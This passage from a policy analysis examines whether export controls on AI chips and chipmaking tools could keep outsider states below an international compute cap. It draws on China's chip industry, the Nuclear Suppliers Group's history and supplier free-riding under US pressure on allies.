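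The evidence from spending is also inconclusive. The investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The increase was larger after 2022, at 69 percent compared with 47 percent in 2019, but the 2019 round also followed American measures against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. Only the first round clearly came before American pressure, and one round is too few to show a trend.

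Huawei's market share rose sharply after the controls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, and Huawei's Eric Xu said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). Like Nvidia's falling share, this shows that Huawei gained customers, but not that it made more chips than it would have without the controls.

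Those customers may still help Huawei improve. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies have spent years finding its faults. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei now that the controls push more of their work onto Ascend chips. American Affairs similarly says that competition with the United States over AI is the main reason for the adoption of Chinese chipmaking tools.

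The best evidence on the other side is that China kept developing its own chips when Washington loosened export controls. IFP reports that after Washington allowed sales of the H20 again, Chinese regulators banned imports of it, apparently to promote domestic chips. This is good evidence that renewed sales will not end China's effort now. It is weaker evidence about what China would have done without any controls, because a government that has been cut off once has reason to keep developing its own chips even when supply resumes.

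To separate the two causes, researchers would need to know what Chinese plants would have bought if foreign tools had stayed available. They could compare the orders of plants that lost access with those of similar plants that kept it, or compare progress in tools that came under control at different times. A rough version of the second comparison gives weak evidence against the idea that denial speeds up mastery. Chinese toolmakers are strongest in etching and coating, and weakest in lithography, where the controls have been tightest. The evidence is weak because lithography is also the hardest to master.

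Controls can increase a country's chipmaking effort while reducing its output, so it also matters which one is measured. If controls lead a country to spend twice as much on chipmaking, but it gets only a third as many chips for each yuan because it lacks the best tools, its output falls by a third. Something like this has probably happened in China. The controls gave Chinese suppliers more money and more willing customers, yet China almost certainly makes fewer AI chips than it would with EUV machines and open access to TSMC. The extra effort could raise output later, when the new machines work, so denial may be less successful over twenty years than it looks over five.

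### Chinese output against a cap

Huawei's output is tiny beside Nvidia's, but it is large beside a fixed cap. The table shows how long Huawei would need to make enough chips for a 90-day run at each of the proposed caps, using the chip counts worked out earlier for H100s at 40 percent of peak speed:

| Cap (FLOP) | At 120,000 H100-equivalents a year (Chinese HBM only) | At 404,000 a year (IFP's upper figure) | At 880,000 a year (Epoch AI, all memory) |
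|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1 day | 7 hours | 3 hours |
| 10^25 | 10 days | 3 days | 32 hours |
| 10^26 | 14 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 10^27 | 2.7 years | 10 months | 4.5 months |

Even if Huawei lost all its foreign memory, it could supply the chips for a run at 10^26 in just over three months. Only the highest cap would be out of reach for long, and by 2028 Huawei could probably make enough chips for a run at that cap in about four months with Chinese HBM alone.

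These times assume that Ascend chips train models as efficiently as Nvidia's, which they do not. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's own published training runs have used only several thousand chips, but that many is enough to reach a low cap. A cluster of 4,000 of the older 910B, which has 38 percent of an H100's speed, could reach 10^24 FLOP in under three weeks, or in under six weeks at half the efficiency.

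The growth of Chinese chip output is a bigger problem for containment than its present size. Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. It considers this a failure to catch up, since Nvidia may make far more as early as 2028. That gap would give the US a large lead in a race, but under a fixed cap, Huawei's output would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs of 10^27 FLOP.

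### Whether another state could follow

Twelve years after Beijing set up its chip fund, China still lacks enough memory and a proven lithography machine of its own, despite a huge home market, thousands of engineers and several years in which it could import most of the tools. No other likely outsider has these advantages. A smaller state that began after a cap took effect would probably need well over a decade to make modern AI chips in quantity, if it ever could.

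A state would need far less to break a low cap. Nvidia's V100, a 2017 chip made without EUV, is about an eighth as fast as an H100, so around 2,600 of them could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. About 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer. Even if only 12 percent worked, as in Epoch AI's example, a plant would need fewer than 400 wafers, and a large plant processes tens of thousands a month. The state would still need a design, suitable memory and a plant that can make chips of that generation. This helps explain why the MIRI draft extends its controls to tools for chips far less advanced than today's.

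Few countries outside the main supplier states have such a plant. Ireland and Israel do, but the plants belong to Intel and depend on the same foreign toolmakers as other plants. If a government seized one, it could probably make some chips before the machines needed parts or repairs that only their makers could provide. Cutting off servicing would therefore do more to contain that state than refusing it new machines.

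All of this changes if China stays outside the cap. China has few AI chips to spare, because Huawei cannot meet demand at home, but an outsider buying from China would need only about 650 of Huawei's 950 chips to get 325 H100-equivalents. In time, China could also sell other outsiders the tools to build their own plants. Denying chips would still slow China down and keep it well behind in total computing power. But it could keep China, or a country that China chose to supply, below only the highest of the proposed caps, and perhaps for no more than a few years.

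If China joined, inspectors would monitor SMIC's plants as they would TSMC's, and the remaining outsiders would have no supplier of advanced tools. The danger would then be that China left later with its engineers and much of its industry intact. It would have good reason to keep that industry going as insurance, since it could not be sure that the United States would stay in the agreement. Finished chips would therefore be a safer reward for the coalition to offer China for joining than EUV machines.

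## What the Nuclear Suppliers Group achieved against outsiders

Nuclear exporters have been refusing goods to outsiders for half a century, long enough to show how denial holds up over decades. They began after a failure. In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied along with American heavy water. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, a history based on British archives, notes that the reactor had no safeguards, partly because Canada agreed to supply it before the IAEA existed. (Safeguards are inspections and records that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons.)

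In 1975 Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London to agree on terms for nuclear sales. These meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 member governments.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is informal. Its own account of its history and rules, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), explains that members adopt its guidelines by consensus and that these are not legally binding. The group has no secretariat or general budget, and it does not vote on sales. Each government puts the guidelines into its own law and decides on its own licences. If a member refuses to sell certain industrial goods, it notifies the others, and they are supposed to consult it before selling the same goods to that buyer.

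### From one reactor to a whole country

The NSG is one of several overlapping arrangements:

| Rule | Who follows it | What it covers | What a buyer without nuclear weapons must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Every party, as a legal duty | Nuclear material, and equipment made specially to process, use or produce it | Safeguards on the material concerned |
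| Zangger Committee (1971) | Exporters that belong to the treaty | A list of the goods that Article III.2 refers to | Safeguards, a promise not to make explosives, and the same terms on resale |
| NSG trigger list (1978) | NSG members, voluntarily | Much the same goods, plus related technology | Safeguards on imports at first, and on all its nuclear activities since 1992 |
| NSG dual-use list (1992) | NSG members, voluntarily | Industrial goods that could also help to make a bomb | Checks on how it will use the goods |

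A trigger list names goods whose sale triggers safeguards. According to the IAEA, the Zangger Committee published the first one in 1974. But the committee only interprets the treaty, which France, a major exporter, had refused to join. The United States wanted a group that could include France.

The most important difference is between safeguards on imported goods and full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a state's nuclear material and activities. Suppose a country buys one reactor and builds another itself. Under Article III.2, inspectors track the fuel in the imported reactor, but the country can legally make plutonium for bombs in the one it built. If the seller requires full-scope safeguards, the country must open both reactors to inspectors or go without the import.

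Chip suppliers would face the same choice. They could inspect only the chips they sell, or refuse to sell any until the buyer opens all its large clusters to inspection. Only the second approach would reveal a forbidden training run on smuggled or domestically made chips. The Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on Article III, but a compute cap would need something closer to the NSG's later rule.

The NSG took 17 years to adopt full-scope safeguards. By Stewart's account, four of the seven founders favored them in 1975 and two more would have accepted them if France had. France refused, and after September 1977 the full group did not meet again until March 1991. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program revived it, and France was by then preparing to join the treaty. In April 1992 the members, 27 according to Hansard (1992), met in Warsaw and adopted both full-scope safeguards and the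 dual-use list, which had 67 categories (NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*). In 2004 they added a "catch-all" rule, which lets a government stop the sale of an unlisted item that might be meant for a weapons program.

### Outsiders that built weapons

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. Israel had them before the NSG existed, and India's first nuclear test prompted the group's founding. Pakistan is therefore the best case for judging whether the group could contain an outsider. South Africa, which was also outside the treaty at the time, built six simple bombs, largely with its own technology and with no more than 400 people.

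A country that wants a bomb needs either plutonium, which it can extract from used reactor fuel by reprocessing, or highly enriched uranium. Pakistan first tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. France canceled the sale under American pressure, but by then Pakistan had begun to enrich uranium. The engineer A. Q. Khan had obtained designs for gas centrifuges from the European enrichment company URENCO, and he knew its suppliers. Gas centrifuges are fast-spinning cylinders that separate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

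The trigger list covered equipment designed for enrichment, so Pakistan mostly bought parts that had other industrial uses. One was the inverter, a device that changes the frequency of an electricity supply. Factories use inverters to control motors, and a few high-frequency models can drive centrifuges. Britain learned in 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, but did not decide to control their export until October 1978. The NSG was no longer meeting by then, so Britain had to approach other governments one at a time.

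British officials identified five other countries that made suitable inverters and six that might. They listed at least ten more that could probably make them, including China, Israel and Brazil, but did not approach these countries. One trade official doubted that the control would stop Pakistan and worried about its effect on other exports. Later, some governments controlled such goods and others did not.

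Washington was concentrating on stopping reprocessing, a route that Pakistan had largely abandoned. The chip controls had similar gaps when BIS restricted chips but not memory or rented computing power. Iraq exploited another gap. Although it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it bought uncontrolled industrial goods and used them to make equipment on the trigger list.

Pakistan's success then helped other countries. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Khan's network arranged the sales to those last three countries. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), the nuclear analyst David Albright thinks Pakistan's government approved the transfers to North Korea but not those to Libya or most of those to Iran. Albright also thinks networks of this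 size are rare because they are hard to organize.

An outsider that obtains the technology despite denial can therefore supply it to other outsiders. This could happen faster with AI, because Khan's customers still had to assemble and run thousands of centrifuges, while someone who receives a finished model needs only enough chips to run it.

### States that gave up

Suppliers used the threat of denial to change South Korea's plans. After President Nixon announced that American allies would have to do more for their own defense, South Korea tried to buy heavy-water reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) uses diplomatic records to describe how the United States stopped it. Washington threatened to withhold financing for reactors it had already sold to South Korea and to end all nuclear trade. Canada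 also threatened to withhold its reactors. France agreed to withdraw its offer if someone compensated it.

South Korea began to back down from its nuclear weapons effort in January 1976 and dropped it by 1981. American analysts had expected the country to be able to obtain a weapon within ten years. The threat to its nuclear industry was only part of the pressure, because South Korea also depended on American troops for protection against North Korea.

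Romania belonged to the treaty but wanted to be able to build a bomb at short notice. It was skilled at playing suppliers off against one another. In 1978, after the NSG had published its guidelines, Romania bought shielded chambers for extracting plutonium from a French company that offered a lower price and lighter inspections than its American competitor. It then stopped buying nuclear technology from the West, partly because it feared full-scope safeguards. In 1985 it extracted some plutonium by itself.

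Romania gave up its nuclear ambitions after the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in 1989. Gheorghe gives the NSG much of the credit because the new government could not have bought what it needed to continue, but the revolution seems at least as good an explanation.

The timing also casts doubt on how much the 1992 rule achieved. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty in 1991, while its white-minority government was negotiating the end of its rule. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, but both had agreed to put all their nuclear material under safeguards in December 1991, four months before the NSG adopted its rule. A few suppliers had already required full-scope safeguards, including the United States under a 1978 law, and that may have helped. But Argentina and Brazil had also replaced military governments with civilian ones, and their rivalry had eased.

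The NSG made the reward for joining the treaty fairly reliable, since a government that accepted inspections could usually expect to buy a reactor. By the group's own account, members have refused listed goods to few treaty parties, and almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programs outside safeguards. Washington's record on chips gives outsiders much less reason to expect that joining a compute cap would secure their supply.

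### What researchers disagree about

Researchers disagree about whether controls on nuclear technology slowed the spread of the bomb, and if so, why. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied the history of about 20 centrifuge programs and the technical demands of the machine, and concludes that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods. Kemp's team interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries (MIT News, *3 Questions*). Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources.

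The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and the tools for making one have improved ever since. Kemp thinks the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. The remaining difficulty is running a research program, at which Libya and perhaps Iraq failed. Kemp would therefore focus more on why states want nuclear weapons.

Albright (2001), in *Preventing Illegal Exports*, found that few countries seeking a bomb had managed without foreign equipment, materials or technology. Some may have bought parts they could have made themselves. An early study for the US Atomic Energy Commission, described in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, but would need help to do it quickly. If so, denial can delay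 an outsider but not contain it indefinitely.

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive nuclear assistance, such as bomb material or help with plants to make it. Kroenig considers ordinary civilian help, such as work on a power reactor, less dangerous. But *Atomic Assistance* (Fuhrmann 2012) argues that civilian help also makes weapons programs more likely, especially in states that face security threats. If Fuhrmann is right, rewarding a state with technology can help it break the agreement later. This risk is clear with chips, because the same chips can serve a hospital or train a forbidden model.

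*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) examined the threat of American economic and political penalties, using a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new list of sanctions cases, and histories of South Korea and Taiwan. Since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to stop weapons programs that were already running, but the threat of them has deterred states that depended on the United States from starting one. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

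The successes are easy to miss because deterring a government from starting a weapons program leaves little trace. Suppose ten governments want a nuclear bomb. Eight depend heavily on American trade and protection, so they never start. The other two have little to lose, so they start anyway and continue under sanctions. A count of only the cases where Washington imposed sanctions would show two failures out of two, even though the threat of sanctions stopped eight of the ten governments.

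Evidence from chip controls could mislead in the same way. China, the most visible target, is unusually able to get around them. A smaller state that stayed under a cap to keep its supply would produce no court cases or seizures to study. However, the penalties Miller studied went far beyond withholding nuclear goods, so a coalition that withheld only chips would probably deter fewer states.

In a later article, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller argues that civilian nuclear power can discourage states from building weapons. It gives them more technical skill, but it also makes a secret weapons program easier to notice and sanctions more costly. Chips might have the same effect if suppliers sold them early and could credibly threaten to stop.

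Gheorghe explains the slower spread of nuclear weapons by competition between sellers. The study identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, using sources in eight languages and documents from 20 archives. It divides the record into three periods:

| Period | Relations between the great powers | New nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
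| 1945–1974 | Intense US-Soviet rivalry | 7 |
| 1975–1990 | Milder rivalry, with cooperation in the NSG | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | United States dominant | 1, while South Africa disarmed |

In the 1950s, before the NSG existed, India negotiated with France, Britain, Canada, the United States and the Soviet Union, and let each know that it had other offers. Britain gave it a better reactor design than France had proposed, with fewer conditions. Canada and the United States then provided the CIRUS reactor. Gheorghe thinks the NSG ended this kind of bargaining for the most dangerous equipment, because the United States and the Soviet Union could both make their allies comply.

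Gheorghe calls the NSG of the late 1970s and 1980s highly effective, which is hard to reconcile with Stewart's archives. For most of those years the group did not meet and had no controls on the industrial parts that Pakistan was buying. The two accounts differ partly because Gheorghe's data include sales of whole plants but not of components. The NSG may have done much to end the trade in complete reprocessing plants while a determined buyer assembled a centrifuge plant from parts.

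The same problem affects a claim about Iraq. The publisher's description of Gheorghe's book *Market of Doom* presents Iraq as a latecomer that faced suppliers that were coordinating to restrict sales. But the NSG's history cites purchases by a treaty member, evidently Iraq, as proof that its controls had been too narrow.

The slowdown also fits Miller's explanation. The NSG began in 1975 and the American policy that Miller studied began in 1976, so the dates alone don't show which mattered more. Miller's finding about dependence gives some reason to favor the American threats, because the states that held back were mostly those with the most to lose from a break with Washington, even though the NSG offered every outsider roughly the same terms. A chip coalition should therefore expect better results from outsiders that need its trade or protection as well as its chips.

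### Two exceptions to the rule

In 2005 the United States promised India civilian nuclear cooperation, which the 1992 rule forbade because India had nuclear activities outside safeguards. The NSG agreed to an exemption in September 2008, after India had pledged to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put the civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, tighten its export controls and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The exemption let members sell India nuclear goods for the plants under safeguards, while India kept its bombs and its military reactors.

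The agreement brought more of India's nuclear industry under inspection. Critics point out that imported fuel for power plants lets India save its own uranium for weapons. The exemption also showed other governments that a large country might outlast the rule. In the illustrative example, an outsider without chips has 4, an outsider with chips has 9 and a member has 6. If these are yearly figures, a member would have 240 after 40 years. India's exemption came 16 years after the Warsaw rule, and an outsider that received chips after the same wait would have 280. An outsider that expected an exemption within 24 years would do better to wait than to join.

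Few governments would count on getting an exemption like India's. India was a large market and a useful partner for Washington, which small outsiders usually are not. But the states most likely to win an exemption from a compute cap would also tend to have the engineers and money to exceed it.

China's sales to Pakistan broke the rule without the group's consent. China had agreed to build two power reactors at Chashma, in Pakistan's Punjab province, before it joined the NSG in 2004. It later added more, and maintained that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. The 1992 policy allowed members to honor existing contracts. Other members doubted that the agreement covered the later reactors, but could do little about it. In Gheorghe's theory, one member's objection is enough to stop a sale, but the NSG's rules give no member that power because each government issues its own licences.

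The Chashma reactors are under IAEA safeguards, so China has not given Pakistan an uninspected source of plutonium. The sales still weakened the rule, because Pakistan received reactors without opening the rest of its program to inspection. Russia had strained the rule earlier, when it arranged to supply a nuclear power plant and enriched uranium to India in 1994.

The motive may have been strategic as well as commercial. Kroenig found in *Exporting the Bomb* that states tend to give sensitive nuclear help when it constrains an enemy, and China and Pakistan are both rivals of India. Gheorghe, however, thinks suppliers mainly want market share. A coalition could compensate a supplier for lost sales, as France demanded over South Korea, but money would not satisfy a government that wanted to strengthen a friendly state.

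A chip treaty could at least close the gap that China used by having each member list its existing contracts on the day it joined, with quantities and delivery dates, so that nobody could add to them later. This would be urgent because Chinese companies hold long leases on foreign data centers.

The exemption and the Chashma sales both followed from the NSG's informality. Its consensus rule makes it hard to expel or punish a member. It also lets one government block a change that most others want, as China has done with India's application to join.

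### Where chips differ from nuclear goods

A coalition restricting chips would have far fewer governments to persuade than the Nuclear Suppliers Group did, though losing any one of them would weaken it more. Britain counted more than 20 countries that made, or could have made, one particular centrifuge part. By contrast, one company makes EUV machines, three make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and one makes most of the processors.

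Chips are harder to track than nuclear plants because there are far more of them. Gheorghe counts about 1,700 reactors and sensitive plants worldwide over 75 years, few enough for governments to negotiate the terms of each sale. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Officials cannot negotiate every shipment of chips, so they would have to license large clusters and rely on automatic checks for the rest.

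Nuclear material is also easier to detect than AI chips. It gives off radiation, and inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth and find traces of uranium long after the equipment is gone. Chips leave no such traces. The difference is smaller when centrifuge plants are viewed from outside, since Kemp considers secret ones extremely hard to find. A hidden cluster of a few hundred chips would be similarly hard to find.

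A reactor needs fresh fuel, which gives its supplier a hold over the owner for decades. In the early 1990s, Romania could not get fuel for its two research reactors because it had earlier kept inspectors out. Chips need only ordinary electricity, and although they quickly become obsolete, buyers come back only while better ones are on sale. A hold as lasting as the one fuel gives would therefore require licences that expire.

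Chips are far more useful than nuclear technology in civilian life. Only about 30 countries run nuclear power plants, so most governments lose little if nobody will sell them a reactor, but almost every government wants computing power for its businesses and public services. Denying chips is therefore a stronger threat than any the NSG could make, which is the best reason to think that inducement could work better for chips. Exporters also give up much more by refusing to sell, which will test whether they act together.

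Kemp's argument about time applies to both centrifuges and chips. Denial worked against the centrifuge for a while because most countries found the machine hard to make when it was new. The design stayed the same while their industries improved, and the barrier was gone within about 20 years. A compute cap would likewise keep the target fixed while better algorithms helped outsiders get more out of their chips. But modern chips are much harder to make than centrifuges, so the barrier should last longer for a state that starts with no chip industry or stockpile.

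## Whether chip and tool suppliers would act together

Denying chips to outsiders creates a second free-rider problem among the suppliers. A supplier that refuses an order loses the sale, while every member of the coalition shares the added safety, so each supplier would prefer that the others refuse. Since 2022 the main suppliers have begun restricting many of the same goods, but US allies acted later than the United States and with weaker rules, and the United States has changed its policy several times.

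### Why it helps to have few suppliers

Suppose a supplier earns 3 by selling to an outsider, and every member gains 4 if the outsider stays under the cap. A supplier with no competitor loses 3 by refusing to sell but gains 4, so it refuses even without being paid to do so.

A supplier with competitors achieves nothing by refusing to sell unless they all refuse too. If it thinks each competitor is 90 percent likely to refuse, then with one competitor its expected gain from refusing is 3.6, so it refuses. With three competitors the expected gain is only 2.9, so it sells. Most trade sanctions have this weakness, because goods such as oil and wheat are available from many countries. ASML has no competitor in EUV machines, so no other supplier can fill an order it turns down.

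Suppliers of different products can also free-ride on each other, though in a different way. A country that wants to make its own AI chips needs both lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, so either supplier could stop it by refusing to sell. The supplier that refuses gains 1, while the one that keeps selling gains 4. Something like this happened after 2022, when Chinese firms could not buy EUV machines but kept buying foreign memory for two years.

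One supplier country can still undo the sanction if it sells finished AI chips or EUV lithography machines. A finished chip combines American design, Taiwanese manufacturing, Korean memory and Dutch lithography, so a state outside the cap that can buy chips needs none of these separately. EUV machines are nearly as valuable because they are the hardest tool to copy, and the state may find or make substitutes for the others. The sanction therefore depends most on the United States refusing to sell chips and the Netherlands refusing to sell EUV machines.

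A compute cap could also make it more expensive for suppliers to refuse outsiders' orders. ASML can afford to lose some customers now. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, driven by demand for AI. If members stopped building ever larger data centers, they would order fewer chips and tools, and outsiders' orders would become more valuable just when the coalition asked suppliers to refuse them.

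### How the Netherlands and Japan came to restrict tools

After the United States imposed its October 2022 chip controls, an American official told Reuters that the controls would lose effectiveness over time if other countries didn't join.

The existing forum for such rules was the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on lists of military and dual-use goods. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, it was unsuitable because adding an item requires the agreement of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years. The founding document also rules out controls directed against any particular state. The United States reportedly reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan instead.

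Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023. Japan began to enforce licensing for 23 types of chipmaking tool in July, and the Netherlands followed in September, 11 months after the American rules. Chinese firms stockpiled equipment in the meantime. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

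Neither country needed a new law. The Netherlands relied on an EU provision that lets member states control unlisted goods for public security, and Japan used a trade act from 1949. CSIS concludes that a lack of legal power cannot fully explain the delay, but it leaves open whether American diplomacy or allied reluctance was more to blame. Free-riding would produce a delay like this, since each month of waiting brought in more sales, but so would caution about offending a large customer.

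The allies' rules also remained narrower. The main differences around January 2025 were these:

| Subject | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications | Usually a presumption of denial | A licence requirement; Japan chose not to presume denial |
| Chinese chip and AI companies | Many are on a blacklist, the Entity List | No public equivalent |
| Citizens who help advanced Chinese plants | They need a licence | No restriction |
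| Goods for China's own toolmakers | Specific controls | No specific controls |
| Goods made abroad with national technology | The foreign direct product rule | No equivalent |

In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for sales of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies legally moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea. A coalition whose members controlled only exports from their own countries would have the same problem.

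Some suppliers restrict technology without American pressure when the buyer might become a competitor. South Korea has repeatedly stopped companies from transferring technology to China to protect Korean industry, even when no weapons were involved. Fear of competition gives suppliers a motive to withhold tools, but little reason to refuse finished chips to a small country that will never make its own.

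### Washington's changes of course

The United States led the controls but has also been the least predictable supplier. In 2025 it stopped H20 sales to China and then allowed them again. It loosened the controls further on 13 January 2026, when BIS replaced the presumption of denial for the much stronger H200 with case-by-case review.

Tang and Tran describe the conditions attached to the new licences. Sellers had to certify that exports would not significantly delay American orders, and sales to China could not exceed half of equivalent sales in the United States. Buyers had to identify anyone who would use the chips remotely. The chips had to pass through an American testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan to China, so that the US government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

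Some researchers estimated that these terms would let Chinese companies buy almost a million H200s. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so that many would be enough for three simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^27 FLOP. The total would also exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. Actual deliveries were probably much smaller, because Beijing, rather than the supplier's government, held back many of the imports.

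Even if the United States then cut off sales again and one chip in five failed each year, it would take about five years for a stock of a million chips to become too small for a run of that size.

In November 2026 BIS tightened its rules again, on rented computing power and on sales to five countries along smuggling routes. Morrison Foerster notes that it did so amid predictions of intense congressional oversight. Tang and Tran had earlier found no settled answer to whether Washington wanted to cap China's capability, slow its progress or only influence how it developed. A treaty with a fixed cap would at least settle that question.

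Even a small yearly chance that a supplier will resume sales adds up over decades. If the United States and the Netherlands each have a 2 percent chance of resuming sales in any given year, the chance that both hold out for 30 years is about 30 percent. If the yearly chance is half a percent, the chance that both hold out is about 74 percent. The US record since 2022 suggests a yearly chance much higher than 2 percent.

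That record may be a poor guide to a treaty. BIS can issue a rule that takes effect at once, and can withdraw it almost as easily. Controls set by law or treaty would be harder to drop, because Congress would have to repeal the law and a government leaving the treaty would usually have to give notice. Western governments also kept up joint controls on exports to the Soviet bloc from about 1950 to 1994, through a committee called CoCom. But they had a visible enemy throughout, and if a compute cap worked, there would be no disaster to remind suppliers why they were turning customers away.

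### Pressure on allies

The United States has tried to make up for its allies' weaker rules by claiming authority over their products. In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign tools that contain any chip of American origin, including chips made with American machines. By CSIS's reading, that includes practically every chip in the world. The new rules covered South Korean tools and high-bandwidth memory, though South Korea could be exempted if it adopted equivalent controls.

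As introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), now before Congress, would give the allies that make essential chipmaking tools 150 days to match American controls. They would have to refuse licences to sell or service those tools almost anywhere in China. If an ally did not comply, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to its products.

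Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after reporting what they had done to prevent stockpiling. An ally could therefore have almost eight months, nearly as long as Japan took in 2023.

The bill's supporters make the free-rider argument themselves. In *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026), the economist Samuel Hammond complains that American controls left room for foreign suppliers to "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll their alignment". McGuire adds that chipmaking equipment is the largest export to China from the Netherlands, the second-largest from Japan and the third-largest from the United States. American toolmakers also gain if foreign competitors have to give up sales that the American companies have already lost.

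The Netherlands would bear much of the cost. China should provide about 20 percent of ASML's sales in 2026. 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026) reports a JPMorgan estimate that the MATCH Act could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the ASML sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The Japanese firms Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon face similar pressure.

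In early December 2026, supporters were trying to attach the bill to the annual defense bill and pass it before the holiday recess. The Dutch government first aimed to have it removed, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that if that failed, "our message to the US administration will be to not enforce it" (Stan, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, 2026).

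Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has a stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and insisted that there was "no leakage" from Europe's existing controls (Euronews, *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy*, 2026). The second claim is hard to accept after a Chinese laboratory built an EUV prototype with parts from old ASML machines, although it got them on secondary markets.

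American pressure might still persuade reluctant allies to restrict exports. The Netherlands criticized American restrictions in 2023, then introduced its own controls that year and has tightened them several times since. But getting an ally to pass a rule is easier than getting it to investigate its most valuable company thoroughly.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has made a similar threat to countries that buy chips or pass them on. In its November 2026 rule, BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Possible consequences include import restrictions, new license requirements for advanced chips and a lower status in the American export control system. Foreign companies involved could end up on the Entity List. BIS has not said how much evasion a government could tolerate before facing these consequences, which leaves room for bargaining but also for favoritism.

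All of this pressure depends on US enforcement. No other supplier could put much pressure on the United States if it decided to sell to an outsider. A coalition led by the United States and China would have two enforcers, and each would have a strong reason to object if the other supplied an outsider.

### Retaliation

A state outside the cap can retaliate against a single supplier, even though every member benefits from that supplier's refusal to sell. When the Netherlands was moving toward the American position, China's ambassador there, Tan Jian, warned that "China won't just swallow this", but the Dutch went ahead.

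China's strongest weapon has been the rare earth licensing it began in April 2025. In October it announced much broader controls, ten days after Washington extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend the October controls and the Entity List extension for a year.

The largest supplier thus suspended one of its export controls at least partly because of retaliation. It kept its older restrictions on AI chips, so the episode does not show that China could have forced it to abandon chip denial altogether. A smaller supplier would have found it harder to resist the pressure.

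China has also given itself legal powers that most American allies lack. CSIS counts at least five Chinese laws since 2020 that expand the country's economic weapons, and an October 2024 regulation created a Chinese version of the Entity List. These powers increase the legal risk for suppliers that do business in China.

The danger would be much smaller if China joined the cap, because few other outsiders have as much leverage over suppliers. If China stayed out, members would have to stockpile rare earths together and promise to share them with any supplier China cut off.

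### Ways to hold suppliers to the rule

Members could pay suppliers for refusing to sell, and would only need to cover their lost profit. In the example above, a supplier with three competitors expected to gain 2.9 and lose 3 by refusing, so even a small payment would change its decision. ASML's net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was about 43 percent of sales. At that rate, $9 billion of lost sales would cost it a little under $4 billion in profit.

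Compensation for lost sales would be hard to set because nobody can observe a sale that did not happen. A company would have good reason to exaggerate what the outsider would have bought, and governments would have to argue with it over the amount every year for decades. Voters might also object to paying one of Europe's most profitable companies.

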